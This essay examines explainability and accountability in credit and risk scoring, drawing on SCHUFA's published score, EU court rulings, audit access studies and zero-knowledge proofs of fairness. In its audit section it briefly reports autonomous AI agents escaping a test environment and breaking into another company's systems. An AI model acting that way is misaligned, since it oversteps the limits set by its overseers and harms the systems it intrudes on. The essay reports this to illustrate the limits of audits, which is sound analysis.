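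This is a good argument against stand-ins for a model, but it doesn't apply to every partial explanation. The lender's sentence to Ana about an income of €38,000, for example, comes from the real rule. Rudin's objection to counterfactuals is that the firm doesn't know what is easy or hard for a particular applicant to change. If Ana had the rule, she could work out every change that would get her to 50 points, including removing two false entries.

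Rudin's best-known example is a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from the Broward County data. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. If New York had used a list like this, Rodriguez would have seen at once that the answer about prison discipline had no effect on his prediction. A young man would also have seen that the list treats him differently from a young woman with the same record, and he could have objected without any statistics.

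A simple rule can still be secret. Ana's lender uses a rule that she could apply in her head, but it doesn't disclose the rule. Rudin thinks commercial incentives explain much of the preference for complicated models, since a company will struggle to charge for a rule that fits on an index card. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

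### Do simple models predict worse?

If a published rule were much less accurate than a secret one, people might find more mistakes only because there were more to find. Rudin denies that published rules are normally much less accurate when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or previous convictions. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one for every task.

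The evidence on COMPAS favours Rudin. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS's predictions for 7,214 defendants in Broward County with those of a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions. The formula was right 66.8% of the time and COMPAS 65.4%. A more flexible model with seven inputs did no better, at 65.2%. All three were wrong about roughly one defendant in three, and publishing a formula does not make it more accurate.

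Evidence from lending is similar. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain black-box models of home equity loans. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead. Rudin and Joanna Radin report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that neural networks and classical statistical models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, which was within the margin of error, and that interpretable models matched the best black box. But a competition dataset is tidier than a lender's own records. A difference of even one point would also matter to a large lender, because it would mean 1,000 more wrong predictions per 100,000 applicants.

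The simplest method did perform worse in one medical project. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana, Yin Lou, Johannes Gehrke and colleagues, describes an earlier attempt to predict which pneumonia patients would die, in which a neural network scored 0.86 and a standard weighted sum scored 0.77. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

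The researchers nevertheless decided against using the network on patients. A separate method that produced readable rules had learned from the same data that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Doctors relying on a model that rated these patients as low-risk could have sent them home. The doctors could remove a rule they could read, but they could not tell what else the network had learned.

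Caruana and colleagues later built a model that has a curve for each input and a few charts for pairs of inputs, and sums the values read from them. On their pneumonia data it scored 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest, a standard black-box method. A patient could look up and add the values, though probably only with help. The first project therefore lost accuracy because it used straight lines, and the researchers could avoid that loss without hiding anything.

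For the credit decisions that concern Ana, a lender that published its rule would probably lose little accuracy, though applicants could game the rule and competitors could copy it. This evidence doesn't establish whether accuracy would hold up for photographs or free text, where the inputs have no meaningful columns.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA's new credit score has been a large-scale test of this approach since March 2026. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people and calls the score the world's first completely transparent one for credit checks. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists all twelve criteria with the minimum and maximum points for each.

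Suppose Ana asks SCHUFA for her score, and that her file is correct.

| Criterion | Range | Ana's entry | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Ten years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | Five years | 59 |
| Age of current address | 0–94 | One year | 6 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Account and card inquiries or openings, past year | 0–117 | One | 82 |
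| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past year | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Credit status | 0–19 | No instalment loan | 9 |
| Mortgage or guarantee for one | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| Total | 100–999 | | 741 |

The steps within each criterion are public too. SCHUFA gives an address no points for the first seven months, then 6, and more with each further year, up to 63 in the tenth. It waits 30 days after a full year before raising the points, so Ana still has 6.

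If a company had falsely reported that Ana defaulted and settled the debt last month, she would get 100 points instead of 264, and her score would be 577. She could work out exactly how many points she lost and how the loss would shrink over time. SCHUFA awards 135 points once the settlement is a year old and 152 after two years. A false report of an *unpaid* default would hurt her more, because SCHUFA would then calculate no score and only tell the lender that a default exists.

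She could also catch a kind of mistake that no list of data would reveal. Suppose she had applied for three credit cards within three weeks and made no other such inquiries that year. SCHUFA counts several account or card inquiries within 28 days as one, so she should get 82 points. If the software counted them as three, she would get none. She would find nothing wrong with her file, because all three inquiries are genuine. She could discover the mistake only by knowing the rule, and this is the best argument for publishing it.

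Ana can verify that SCHUFA gave her 6 points, but the published points do not show whether the rule is good. SCHUFA's page on the address criterion refers to statistics but gives no default rates, so she cannot verify that someone who has lived at an address for twenty years deserves 94.

### What consumers have made of it

The consumer advice centres in Germany's federal states began to hear complaints within weeks. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by their national federation, vzbv, analyses cases from March to May. vzbv selected particularly striking cases, so they don't show how common the problems are.

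Many of the complaints concern the rule itself. One man with more than €300,000 available and no debts felt harmed by his score of 695. A 22-year-old objected that the criteria treat ordinary facts about being young as risks. Another person asked what their flat had to do with their finances. People could hardly have objected so specifically if the formula were secret. But their objections don't prove that the model is wrong. The man's savings are not among the twelve criteria, and whether his score should have been higher depends on how often people with similar files repay.

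Other people still could not understand their scores. They had been in a better category under the old system and dropped under the new one without changing anything they did. When they asked why, SCHUFA sent some of them general descriptions of the method. Publishing the new rule doesn't help someone who wants to know why their score changed, because the old rule remains secret.

In a complaint similar to Ana's situation, a man thought that SCHUFA had the wrong date for his move to his current address. By his account, SCHUFA would correct it only if he supplied an official certificate of registration at his own expense, and it did not tell him where the date came from. If Ana had lived at her address for ten years and SCHUFA had recorded one, the open rule would let her calculate that the error lowered her score by 57 points, from 798 to 741. But she might then face the same demand, and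 her score would still be 741 even though she had found the error.

Figures on errors are scarce. *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025), a vzbv position paper from before the new score, reports that a quarter of the responses to a public call about credit scoring concerned false data, though the vzbv notes that this figure is not representative. The vzbv also argues that people cannot check whether the agency used correct data unless they know which data went into a score and with what weight. That is too strong as a general claim, because many Americans found errors in their credit reports without knowing any weights. Measuring what the published points add would require comparing how many errors people find and correct under the new score and under the old one.

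### The scores consumers do not see

In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA also sells assessments the new rule does not cover. Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score: Was Verbraucher offenbar nicht sehen* (2026) summarises their findings. SCHUFA has offered lenders a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, and they request it about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also get data from a pool of 40 criteria.

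IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) explains that the mortgage score uses different characteristics and weights, and SCHUFA plans more specialised models. The additional data include the number of loans someone has and the size of their credit and leasing commitments. Ana could therefore recompute her 741 correctly and still be refused a mortgage based on a score she has never seen.

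SCHUFA denies breaking a promise. It says it never announced that it would offer only one score, and that the new one will replace six earlier scores for particular industries, such as banking and telecommunications, by the end of 2028. This is a fair answer to the accusation, but it doesn't help a mortgage applicant. SCHUFA also says that consumers and companies now see the same score, which is true of the new score but easy to misread as covering everything a lender receives.

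IT Finanzmagazin, a trade publication that had welcomed the new score, defends the banks' wish for special models, arguing that a bank would be doing its job badly if it assessed a €500,000 mortgage in the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan. This argument shows only that lenders need more than one rule. The article gives no reason why a different model must be hidden, and SCHUFA could publish a second table of points for mortgages.

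The mortgage score gets about 300 requests a week, or some 15,600 a year, so it affects far fewer people than the standard score. The slow changeover to the new score probably matters more for now. Jäger reports that only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business partners were due to use it at first, that half were expected to by the end of 2026, and that the banks would take until 2028 to change over. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia criticised the uncertainty about which score a company would use in the meantime. Banks also apply their own criteria and look at income and spending, which SCHUFA's points leave out, so for many loan applicants the published rule is at most part of the basis for the decision.

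Schaaf (2026) reports in *Schufa* that since 20 November SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most. In June, the vzbv had asked whether the new law would reliably cover every external credit score. This is the important question for a mortgage applicant, because the right that the Federal Court of Justice confirmed in October applies only after a refusal.

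## The view that a court, auditor or mathematical proof should check the secret

A third group of lawyers and computer scientists would treat secret scoring models much as we treat a bank's books. Savers normally leave those to auditors and regulators, who can look at everything without passing it on to the bank's competitors. On this view, Ana need not see her lender's rule if someone trustworthy does.

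A checker with the weights could verify in seconds that Ana's score would have been 49 without one missed payment. An auditor with thousands of files could also tell whether the lender's rule treats newcomers worse than their repayment record justifies. Ana couldn't tell this even if the lender published the rule, because she has only her own file. Similarly, a Houston teacher would have needed data on other teachers' pupils to recompute her own score, and a checker bound to secrecy could have used that data. With a checker, it would also matter much less whether Ana is good with numbers.

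### Closed review by a court or authority

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a company claiming a trade secret must submit the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

The customer in that case, known as CK, won her first ruling in October 2019 and asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused on the ground that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling. She went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her.

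The expert said the company should provide CK's own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also said it should supply the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

One score is not enough to test a formula. Suppose Ana's lender falsely claimed to give 1 point for every €1,000 of income, ignore missed payments, and add 4 points for every year at an address. Ana would calculate 30 + 0 + 4 = 34, which is the score she received. Someone could detect the false rule only by trying it on other applicants. For example, it would also give 34 to a person with the same income and time at an address but no missed payments, whose actual score is 64. A court can look at such people's scores without giving Ana their details.

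CK had reason to be suspicious because the information Dun & Bradstreet sent her indicated very good credit standing, yet she had been denied a €10 phone contract because of its assessment. The Vienna court therefore asked whether a reviewer could receive the secret and verify both that it was a trade secret and that the company's account was accurate. The CJEU's answer covers only how to weigh the interests involved. A company must describe the method it actually applied, so a false description breaches its duty, but the judges did not require the reviewer to check the description by running the formula. A reviewer could therefore decide what Ana may see without finding out whether her score is right.

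### Who reviews the secret, and what the person can answer

Under the GDPR, supervisory authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, and their staff must keep it confidential. It is less certain that reviewers have the expertise to assess this information. The Vienna court thought that only an expert could determine what the company had to disclose, but the CJEU did not oblige reviewers to appoint one. A judge and two expert lay judges at the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, Austria's Federal Administrative Court, dealt with a complaint that the data protection authority had failed to decide a case in time, and paused the proceedings until the CJEU had ruled. Mondaq's legal commentary *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further questions about when and how companies should consult reviewers, and more work for the authorities.

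Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association that agencies relying on a trade secret would have to give the authority the information. It added that it could fine agencies that failed to explain their scores or to cooperate.

The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) applied the CJEU's judgment later that year in a case against the credit agency KSV1870. An energy supplier had welcomed a man as a customer and, within a minute, refused him because of his KSV1870 score. The agency said that its calculation was a trade secret. When the authority asked whether it wanted to add anything in light of the judgment, the agency replied that the cases differed and that it had explained its logic well enough. The authority forwarded every statement to the man, and he answered each one. The authority then gave KSV1870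 four weeks to tell him which of his data it had used, what mathematical and statistical principles it had applied, and how each input had affected the result.

So he could answer the company's arguments, but he had not seen the formula they were about. The authority also didn't order anyone to recalculate his score. KSV1870 had already recalculated it by hand, after he threatened to sue over false or incomplete data, and had given him a better score. According to *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870*, a statement by noyb, the campaign group that represented him, he could have had the contract with the new score. By then he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

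How well this would work for Ana depends on the mistake. A reviewer with the rule and her file would also calculate a score of 34 and find nothing wrong. If she objected that she had never missed a payment, the reviewer could see that correcting the record would add 30 points and that she should have passed. To make this objection, she needs to have seen her file but doesn't need to know the weights.

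Closed review helps less when the applicant's file is correct, as with the person described earlier who earned €22,000, had just moved for a permanent job, and scored 48. The reviewer knows that the rule gives few points for a new address but not why the applicant moved, while the applicant knows about the job but not that the address counted. Neither is likely to find the mistake unless the reviewer reveals which factor mattered, so closed review still needs a partial explanation.

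The Vienna court had asked which rights a person keeps if only the court sees the secret. The CJEU did not list any, but said that a court may give the person some or all of the information if they need it for an effective remedy and a fair trial. The Advocate General who advised the CJEU had gone further and proposed that people receive enough information to verify that the explanation is accurate and consistent with the result.

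The EU's trade secrets directive is more specific about lawsuits over stolen secrets. A judge can restrict access to the documents, but must let at least one person from each side and both sides' lawyers see them. A rival accused of stealing the lender's weights would therefore have a clearer right to see them in court than Ana, who was refused a loan because of them.

### What auditors can establish

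An auditor can examine a system before anyone disputes a decision. How much an audit can establish depends on what the firm provides. With query access (often called black-box access), auditors submit applications and record the decisions. They could send Ana's lender pairs of applications that differ only in the years at an address and count how often the decision changes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, because such tests produce evidence about the particular system in use and are easy to repeat.

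Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. Auditors who have the model's weights can search for its failures more thoroughly and study how it reaches an answer. If they also have the training data, documentation and internal test results, they can examine how the firm built the model and design better tests. An auditor with the weights of the model used by Ana's lender would see that a year at an address is worth 4 points, but would need data on past borrowers to check whether people who have just moved repay less often.

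The two papers are compatible, since a minimum may not be enough, but neither measures how much each kind of access adds. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, using small models trained on artificial data. In their first test, a program estimated each model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a lender accepts 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the estimating program was large enough. Access to the model's inner layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap depends on the model's outputs.

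An auditor still needs many answers to make a precise estimate. If a lender accepts about half of all applicants, and the auditor has yes-or-no answers for 50 people in each group, chance alone typically shifts the measured gap in acceptance rates by about ten percentage points. With 1,175 people in each group, this falls to about two points. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) reports that for one model, an audit needed 2,349 cases on average when the auditor saw only the decisions, and 708 when the auditor saw the raw scores behind them. A firm that wants to keep its scores secret could therefore allow about three times as many queries instead.

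All this assumes that the firm answers honestly. In a second test, Goyal and colleagues simulated a firm that sometimes reported the model's answer for a different person. A program given only yes-or-no answers, however many, was no better than chance at spotting the false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its average result rose by 0.08 with access to raw scores and by roughly another 0.11 with access to the inner layers. That is still far from reliable, and these toy models had only five inputs. But the results suggest that query access, which firms find easiest to grant, protects least against a firm that cheats.

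An auditor of Ana's lender could do much better than this. The lender's rule has no inner layers, so anyone with the weights and Ana's file can recompute the 34.

The audited firm may also control the terms of the audit. According to Goyal and colleagues, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only external investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked through seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. A lender that commissions its own audit could set similar limits.

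If auditors check the lender thoroughly and find that 2% of its files contain a serious error, Ana still doesn't know whether hers is one of them.

### Proving that the lender followed its rule

Cryptography would let Ana check the calculation herself without seeing the weights or trusting an auditor. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argued that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. People can't easily tell, for example, whether the published code decided their case. They propose that an organisation fix its rule in advance and later prove that it applied this rule in each case, while keeping the rule secret.

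Ana's lender would publish a commitment to each of its weights before taking any applications. A commitment is a number calculated from the weight and a random number. Nobody can work out the weight from it, and the lender can't later pass off a different weight as the original.

One standard method suits a points rule especially well. It turns a weight w into C(w) = gʷ · hʳ, where g and h are public numbers, r is the random number, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Multiplying two commitments produces a commitment to the sum of their weights. Ana's phone can therefore combine the three published commitments, using the data in her file (30, 2 and 1) as exponents:

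C(2)³⁰ · C(−15)² · C(4)¹ = C(60 − 30 + 4) = C(34)

The phone does all this without learning 2, −15 or 4. The lender then opens the combined commitment by revealing the score of 34 and the random number that goes with it. If the lender had scored her with other weights and arrived at a different total, these numbers would not match the combined commitment.

If the lender wants to hide the score too, it can send a zero-knowledge proof that the committed score is below its threshold, which it has also committed to. Such a proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Someone trying to prove a false statement has only a negligible chance of success.

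This addresses one of the main complaints of people who want the whole rule disclosed. The lender could use the same method to prove that Ana's score would be 49 without one missed payment, or 64 with a corrected file. Northpointe could have proved to Glenn Rodriguez what his COMPAS score would have been with the right answer about prison discipline, without revealing its weights.

But the proof doesn't test whether the recorded data are correct. Ana's file contains two missed payments, the committed rule turns them into −30, and the proof is valid whether or not she missed them. She can find the error only by reading the "2" used in the calculation, which requires a copy of her data but no cryptography. If the lender also hid the inputs and proved only that it had applied its rule to whatever record it held, she would have a valid proof but no way to notice the error.

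A valid proof also does not show that the rule is good. For example, the applicant who moved for a permanent job would still receive a valid proof of the 48.

### Proofs of fairness and of explanations

Neural networks are harder because they do more than add up weighted inputs, so the lender has to prove many more steps. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that gives each applicant a personal fairness certificate. The certificate is a number ε, and everyone whose file lies within distance ε of the applicant's is guaranteed the same decision. The distance ignores protected traits such as sex, so two people who differ only in sex are at distance zero. To find ε, the program measures how far the file is from the nearest point where the decision would change, repeats this for every possible combination of protected traits, and takes the smallest distance.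 The system publishes a lower bound on that distance because a lower bound takes less computation to prove than the exact value.

If €1,000, one missed payment and one year each count as one unit, Ana's certificate would be (50 − 34) ÷ √(2² + 15² + 4²) ≈ 1.02. Anyone whose file is within 1.02 units of hers is also refused, whatever their nationality. Her correct file is 2 units away, so the certificate doesn't cover it. The certificate also wouldn't reveal the disadvantage to newcomers. The rule doesn't use nationality, so changing a person's nationality never changes the decision, and the points for years at an address don't count as unequal treatment.

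Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, dealt with explanations. A lender could use one model to decide and another to explain, or adjust the settings of the explanation method until the result looked harmless. ExpProof prevents this for the attribution method LIME. It works as follows:

1. The lender commits to its weights and to a random number. The settings for LIME are either public or part of the commitment.
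2. The applicant sends a random number of their own. The two numbers together determine which altered versions of the applicant's file LIME will try, so neither side can choose them.
3. The lender runs its model on these files, 300 in the experiments, and fits a weighted sum to the answers.
4. It sends the decision, the explanation, and a proof that both came from the committed model.
5. The applicant's device checks the proof.

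In both systems, producing a proof took much longer than checking it. ExpProof checked a proof in at most 0.12 seconds, and its proofs were no larger than 13 kilobytes. FairProof's checks took seconds. Both used tiny neural networks, with fewer than 1,000 parameters in ExpProof's case, and the FairProof paper warns that its method may not be practical for very large models. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) handles far larger models by proving a bound on the fairness of the whole model, calculated from its parameters. This gives the public some assurance about the model, but it doesn't give Ana a certificate for her own case.

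| System | What it proves | Size of neural network | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Similar people get the same decision as this applicant | Two hidden layers with 2 to 8 units each | 1.17 minutes on average for German credit data |
| ExpProof | The lender computed this explanation correctly | Two layers with 16 units each | Up to about 1.5 minutes |
| FairZK | A bound on the fairness of the whole model | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |

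A minute or two per applicant is tolerable for a mortgage, though probably not for an energy supplier that answers within a minute. ExpProof also has more serious limits than speed. It keeps secret only what the decision and the explanation don't already reveal. LIME would reveal her lender's weights to Ana, so the proof would only confirm that they were the right ones. ExpProof also can't stop a firm from training a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that this would require a further proof about how the firm trained the model.

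Like the simpler proof, both systems start from the applicant's data. In the experiments, the applicant supplies this data, so there is no credit file that could contain errors. A real lender adds entries from credit agencies, and neither system would detect that Ana's missed payments were recorded by mistake.

### Who raises the alarm

Critics can object that a checker needs a reason to start checking. If that reason has to be a complaint, Ana must first suspect a mistake, so the burden of noticing errors returns to her, even though she knows the least about the model.

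The objection is strongest against closed review. Under the CJEU's ruling, the firm hands over its secrets only after someone has asked for an explanation and the firm has resisted. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has also limited who can ask (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A man had requested information from a credit agency in 2021, two years after a mail-order company looked up his score. A lower court thought it was enough that such scores can lead to an automatic refusal. The higher court overturned this in June 2026 because nobody had established that a particular decision had seriously affected him. Someone who doesn't know whether a score was used against them may therefore never reach a review.

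Some people do not know they have lost anything. The legal scholar Sonia Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) discusses allegations that employers used Facebook's tools to show job advertisements only to men. Lawyers had trouble finding women to bring the case, because a user can't see which advertisements Facebook has not shown her. Katyal proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers, so that employees who know about a problem can trigger an investigation. Whistleblowers could expose a biased rule or deliberate deception, but a lender's staff are unlikely to know that Ana paid her bills on time.

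Audits and proofs answer much of the objection. A regulator can order audits at regular intervals, and a lender can attach a proof to every decision, whether or not anyone has complained. These checks are better than individual complaints for finding group bias.

Auditors can find some data errors without a complaint by searching for debts that appear twice or comparing a lender's files with those of the banks that supplied the entries. But if Ana's bank wrongly recorded two payments as missed, both files will contain the same error. The FTC's credit report study didn't depend on complaints either, but its participants still had to point out what was false.

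The lender could send every refused applicant the data it had used, along with a proof of the result. Ana then wouldn't need to suspect a mistake before looking, but she would still have to read the list and notice the two missed payments.

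## What a true partial explanation can prove

The three views differ on what a true explanation can prove, whether people understand it, whether it helps them notice errors, whether they can tell when it misleads them, and how much fuller disclosure would harm the firm. The first question is mostly one of logic, and it is easiest to answer if we assume an honest lender and an applicant who reads carefully and draws only valid conclusions.

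### When a decision counts as wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision maker's own standards, because most disputes end in negotiation without reaching a court. They call a lender's decision *normatively correct* if it accepts someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not.

A lender can't know this in advance, so it relies on probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability that someone with the facts x repays, and τ the lender's threshold. The decision is *epistemically correct* if the lender accepts when p(x) > τ and refuses otherwise. In practice the lender has only a model's estimate of p and a file that may misstate x, and an error in either can lead to a wrong decision.

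Suppose a lender's rule is to approve anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If it refuses an applicant whose correct information gives a 90% chance, it has broken its own rule and should reverse the decision.

### Explanations that clash with common sense

Applicants don't know p(x), so they judge an explanation by rules of thumb. Freiesleben and colleagues formalise three such rules and pair each with a common type of explanation. One type, called Anchors, lists conditions under which the model almost always gives similar applicants the same decision.

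| Rule of thumb | Explanation that can clash with it | What a clash proves, if the rule is right |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity: very similar people should get the same decision | Counterfactual | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |
| Monotonicity: more of a good thing, such as income, should not lower someone's chances | LIME | A wrong estimate somewhere nearby |
| Reasons: certain facts are enough to justify a decision | Anchors | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |

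A counterfactual pairs the applicant with a nearby person who gets the opposite decision. "Nearby" means that the two files are almost identical, within a chosen distance of each other. If both people should get the same decision, the lender is wrong about one of them, but the explanation doesn't show which.

Freiesleben and colleagues construct a case in which the decision about the applicant is correct. Applicants differ only in a number x between 0 and 1, which is also their true chance of repaying, and the approval threshold is 0.5. The model estimates that chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

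| Applicant | True chance | Correct decision | Model's estimate | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.20 | 0.20 | Refuse | 0.40 | Refuse |
| x = 0.26 | 0.26 | Refuse | 0.52 | Accept |

The applicant at 0.20 learns that the model accepts people at 0.26 and objects that such a small difference should not matter. The objection is sound, but the model's mistake was accepting the other person, because the lender should have refused both.

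A LIME explanation proves even less, because it only approximates the model with a weighted sum. A negative weight on income would suggest that earning more lowers the estimate, but it shows that the estimate is wrong only if the sum fits the model closely. The sum's average squared error must be smaller than the variance of income's contribution to it. Otherwise, the negative weight may just reflect a poor fit.

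Even a perfect fit may not reveal a wrong decision. In the same example, LIME correctly shows that the model's estimate falls as x rises near x = 0.6, although the true chance rises. At that point the model's estimate is 0.8 and the true chance is 0.6, but everyone within 0.1 of this applicant still gets the right decision.

Anchors have a similar condition. If the model makes exceptions in 5% of the cases an anchor covers, those exceptions could be exactly the people the rule of thumb would treat differently. A clash between the anchor and the rule therefore proves an error only if they overlap in more than 5% of nearby cases.

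All this assumes that the rules of thumb are right, but they have exceptions. A lender may accept an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, who cannot legally sign the contract. Continuity fails at any threshold, even if the model is perfect. For example, Ana's lender refuses people with 49 points and accepts people with 50.

Freiesleben and colleagues also found a clash in real data on 1,000 German borrowers. Their model refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted a request for 1,382. Most people would say that asking for more money shouldn't help. The model was right about only 68% of test cases, and since 70% of the borrowers were good risks, accepting everyone would have been right slightly more often. The odd explanation is a good reason to distrust the model, but it doesn't show that this applicant would have repaid.

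A US notice of principal reasons may not even show which way a factor counted. "Length of residence" doesn't indicate whether the lender thought the period was too short or too long, so readers can't compare the lender's view with their own idea of which way the factor should count.

### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: disagreement among equally good models, wrong inputs, and relevant facts that the model ignored.

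Disagreement arises because developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training. Different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about some people. Suppose Ana's lender could have used any of ten such models. For the applicant who has just moved for a permanent job, three of them would accept and seven would refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues measure the disagreement by the smaller share:

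θ = min(3/10, 7/10) = 0.3

If the correct decision is to accept, seven of the ten models are wrong, and if it is to refuse, three are wrong. A lender that picks one of the ten at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of picking one that is wrong about this applicant.

θ is best read as a measure of how much the decision depended on an arbitrary choice, not as the probability that the refusal is wrong. A lender that refused must have picked one of the seven models that refuse, and those seven are either all right or all wrong. The formula also gives 0.1 both when nine of the ten models refuse and when nine accept, although an applicant whom nine models would accept has a much better case against a refusal. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) draws the same distinction: disagreement shows that a prediction could have been different, whether or not it was correct.

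*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that disagreement among good models may be a sign that a case is hard to predict. If an applicant's true chance of repaying is almost exactly at the threshold, tiny differences between models will change the decision. A lender could reasonably reply that it has to set the threshold somewhere.

The lender could also deny that the models are equally good for people like this applicant. Two models with the same overall accuracy may differ in how well they predict repayment among people who have just moved. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes methods that find where models disagree and use data held back from training to correct them. If such data show that the lender's model is better for recent movers, the other models' predictions count for less.

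The measured disagreement also depends on how the lender builds its set of models. With only ten models, θ tends to come out too low. If half of all possible models would accept someone, θ should be 0.5, but a random set of ten gives about 0.38 on average. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem with the same measure, which they call the conflict ratio, in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. They created artificial data in which half the cases were impossible to predict, so models should have split evenly on them. But 10,000 models trained on one fixed sample mostly agreed. A set of 200 models, each trained on a different random selection from that sample, came much closer to an even split.

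Estimates of how many people this evidence could help vary widely. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports that, in one dataset on reoffending, 44% of people could have received a different prediction from another model whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best model's. In another reoffending dataset, the share was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

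Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement in Catalan prison records. They compared 78 simple scoring rules on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two randomly chosen rules agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78. Most of the disagreement concerned people near the threshold. The rules also had to meet conditions on fairness and on whether each factor raised or lowered the score, which may have made them more alike.

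For most of these people θ would be zero, but that doesn't prove the predictions about them were right, since the rules largely made the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the rules produces, which would let prisoners benefit from disagreement between the rules without having to discover it themselves. This method raised accuracy to 71.2%, from an average of 64.6% for single scoring rules built without the fairness condition. It also cut the share of people wrongly predicted to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but the share of reoffenders it missed rose from 17% to 31%.

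A counterfactual or a list of reasons describes only the model that the lender used, so an applicant couldn't learn from either that other models gave different predictions about them. Freiesleben and colleagues want firms to tell people how much the models' predictions about them differed. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act supports giving this information to the organisation using the system, which for a loan would be the lender.

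### Wrong files and missing facts

The theorem on wrong inputs applies to Ana's case. The lender's decision was wrong if its model is epistemically correct, Ana can prove her true facts, and the model would decide differently on those facts. Her corrected file would pass, so the lender should accept her.

The theorem assumes that the model is right, which is a strong assumption, but one the lender would find hard to dispute. The theorem on disagreement instead assumes that the file is right. If ten models all use Ana's false file and give heavy weight to missed payments, all ten may refuse her. Her θ would then be zero even though the refusal was a mistake.

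This theorem also shows that counterfactuals can prove more than the earlier results suggest. Suppose the lender tells Ana that it would have accepted her with no missed payments. If she proves that she missed none, she has shown that her refusal was wrong, because the record the lender would have accepted is her true record. The limits that Freiesleben and colleagues proved apply to explanations combined with general rules of thumb, whereas Ana is using a fact about herself.

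Freiesleben and colleagues call a neglected fact "overruling evidence" if it would change the epistemically correct decision. An example is the permanent contract of the applicant with the new job. They defend using such evidence with a theorem that decisions based on perfect predictions are, on average, normatively wrong no more often when the predictions use more evidence.

This holds for a threshold of 50% but can fail for others. Suppose a lender requires more than an 80% chance of repayment, and 200 applicants each have an 85% chance on the recorded facts. It accepts them all, and 30 default. New evidence then shows that half of them have a 95% chance and the other half 75%. The lender now accepts only the first half, of whom 5 default, and refuses the second half, of whom 75 would have repaid. Wrong decisions rise from 30 to 80.

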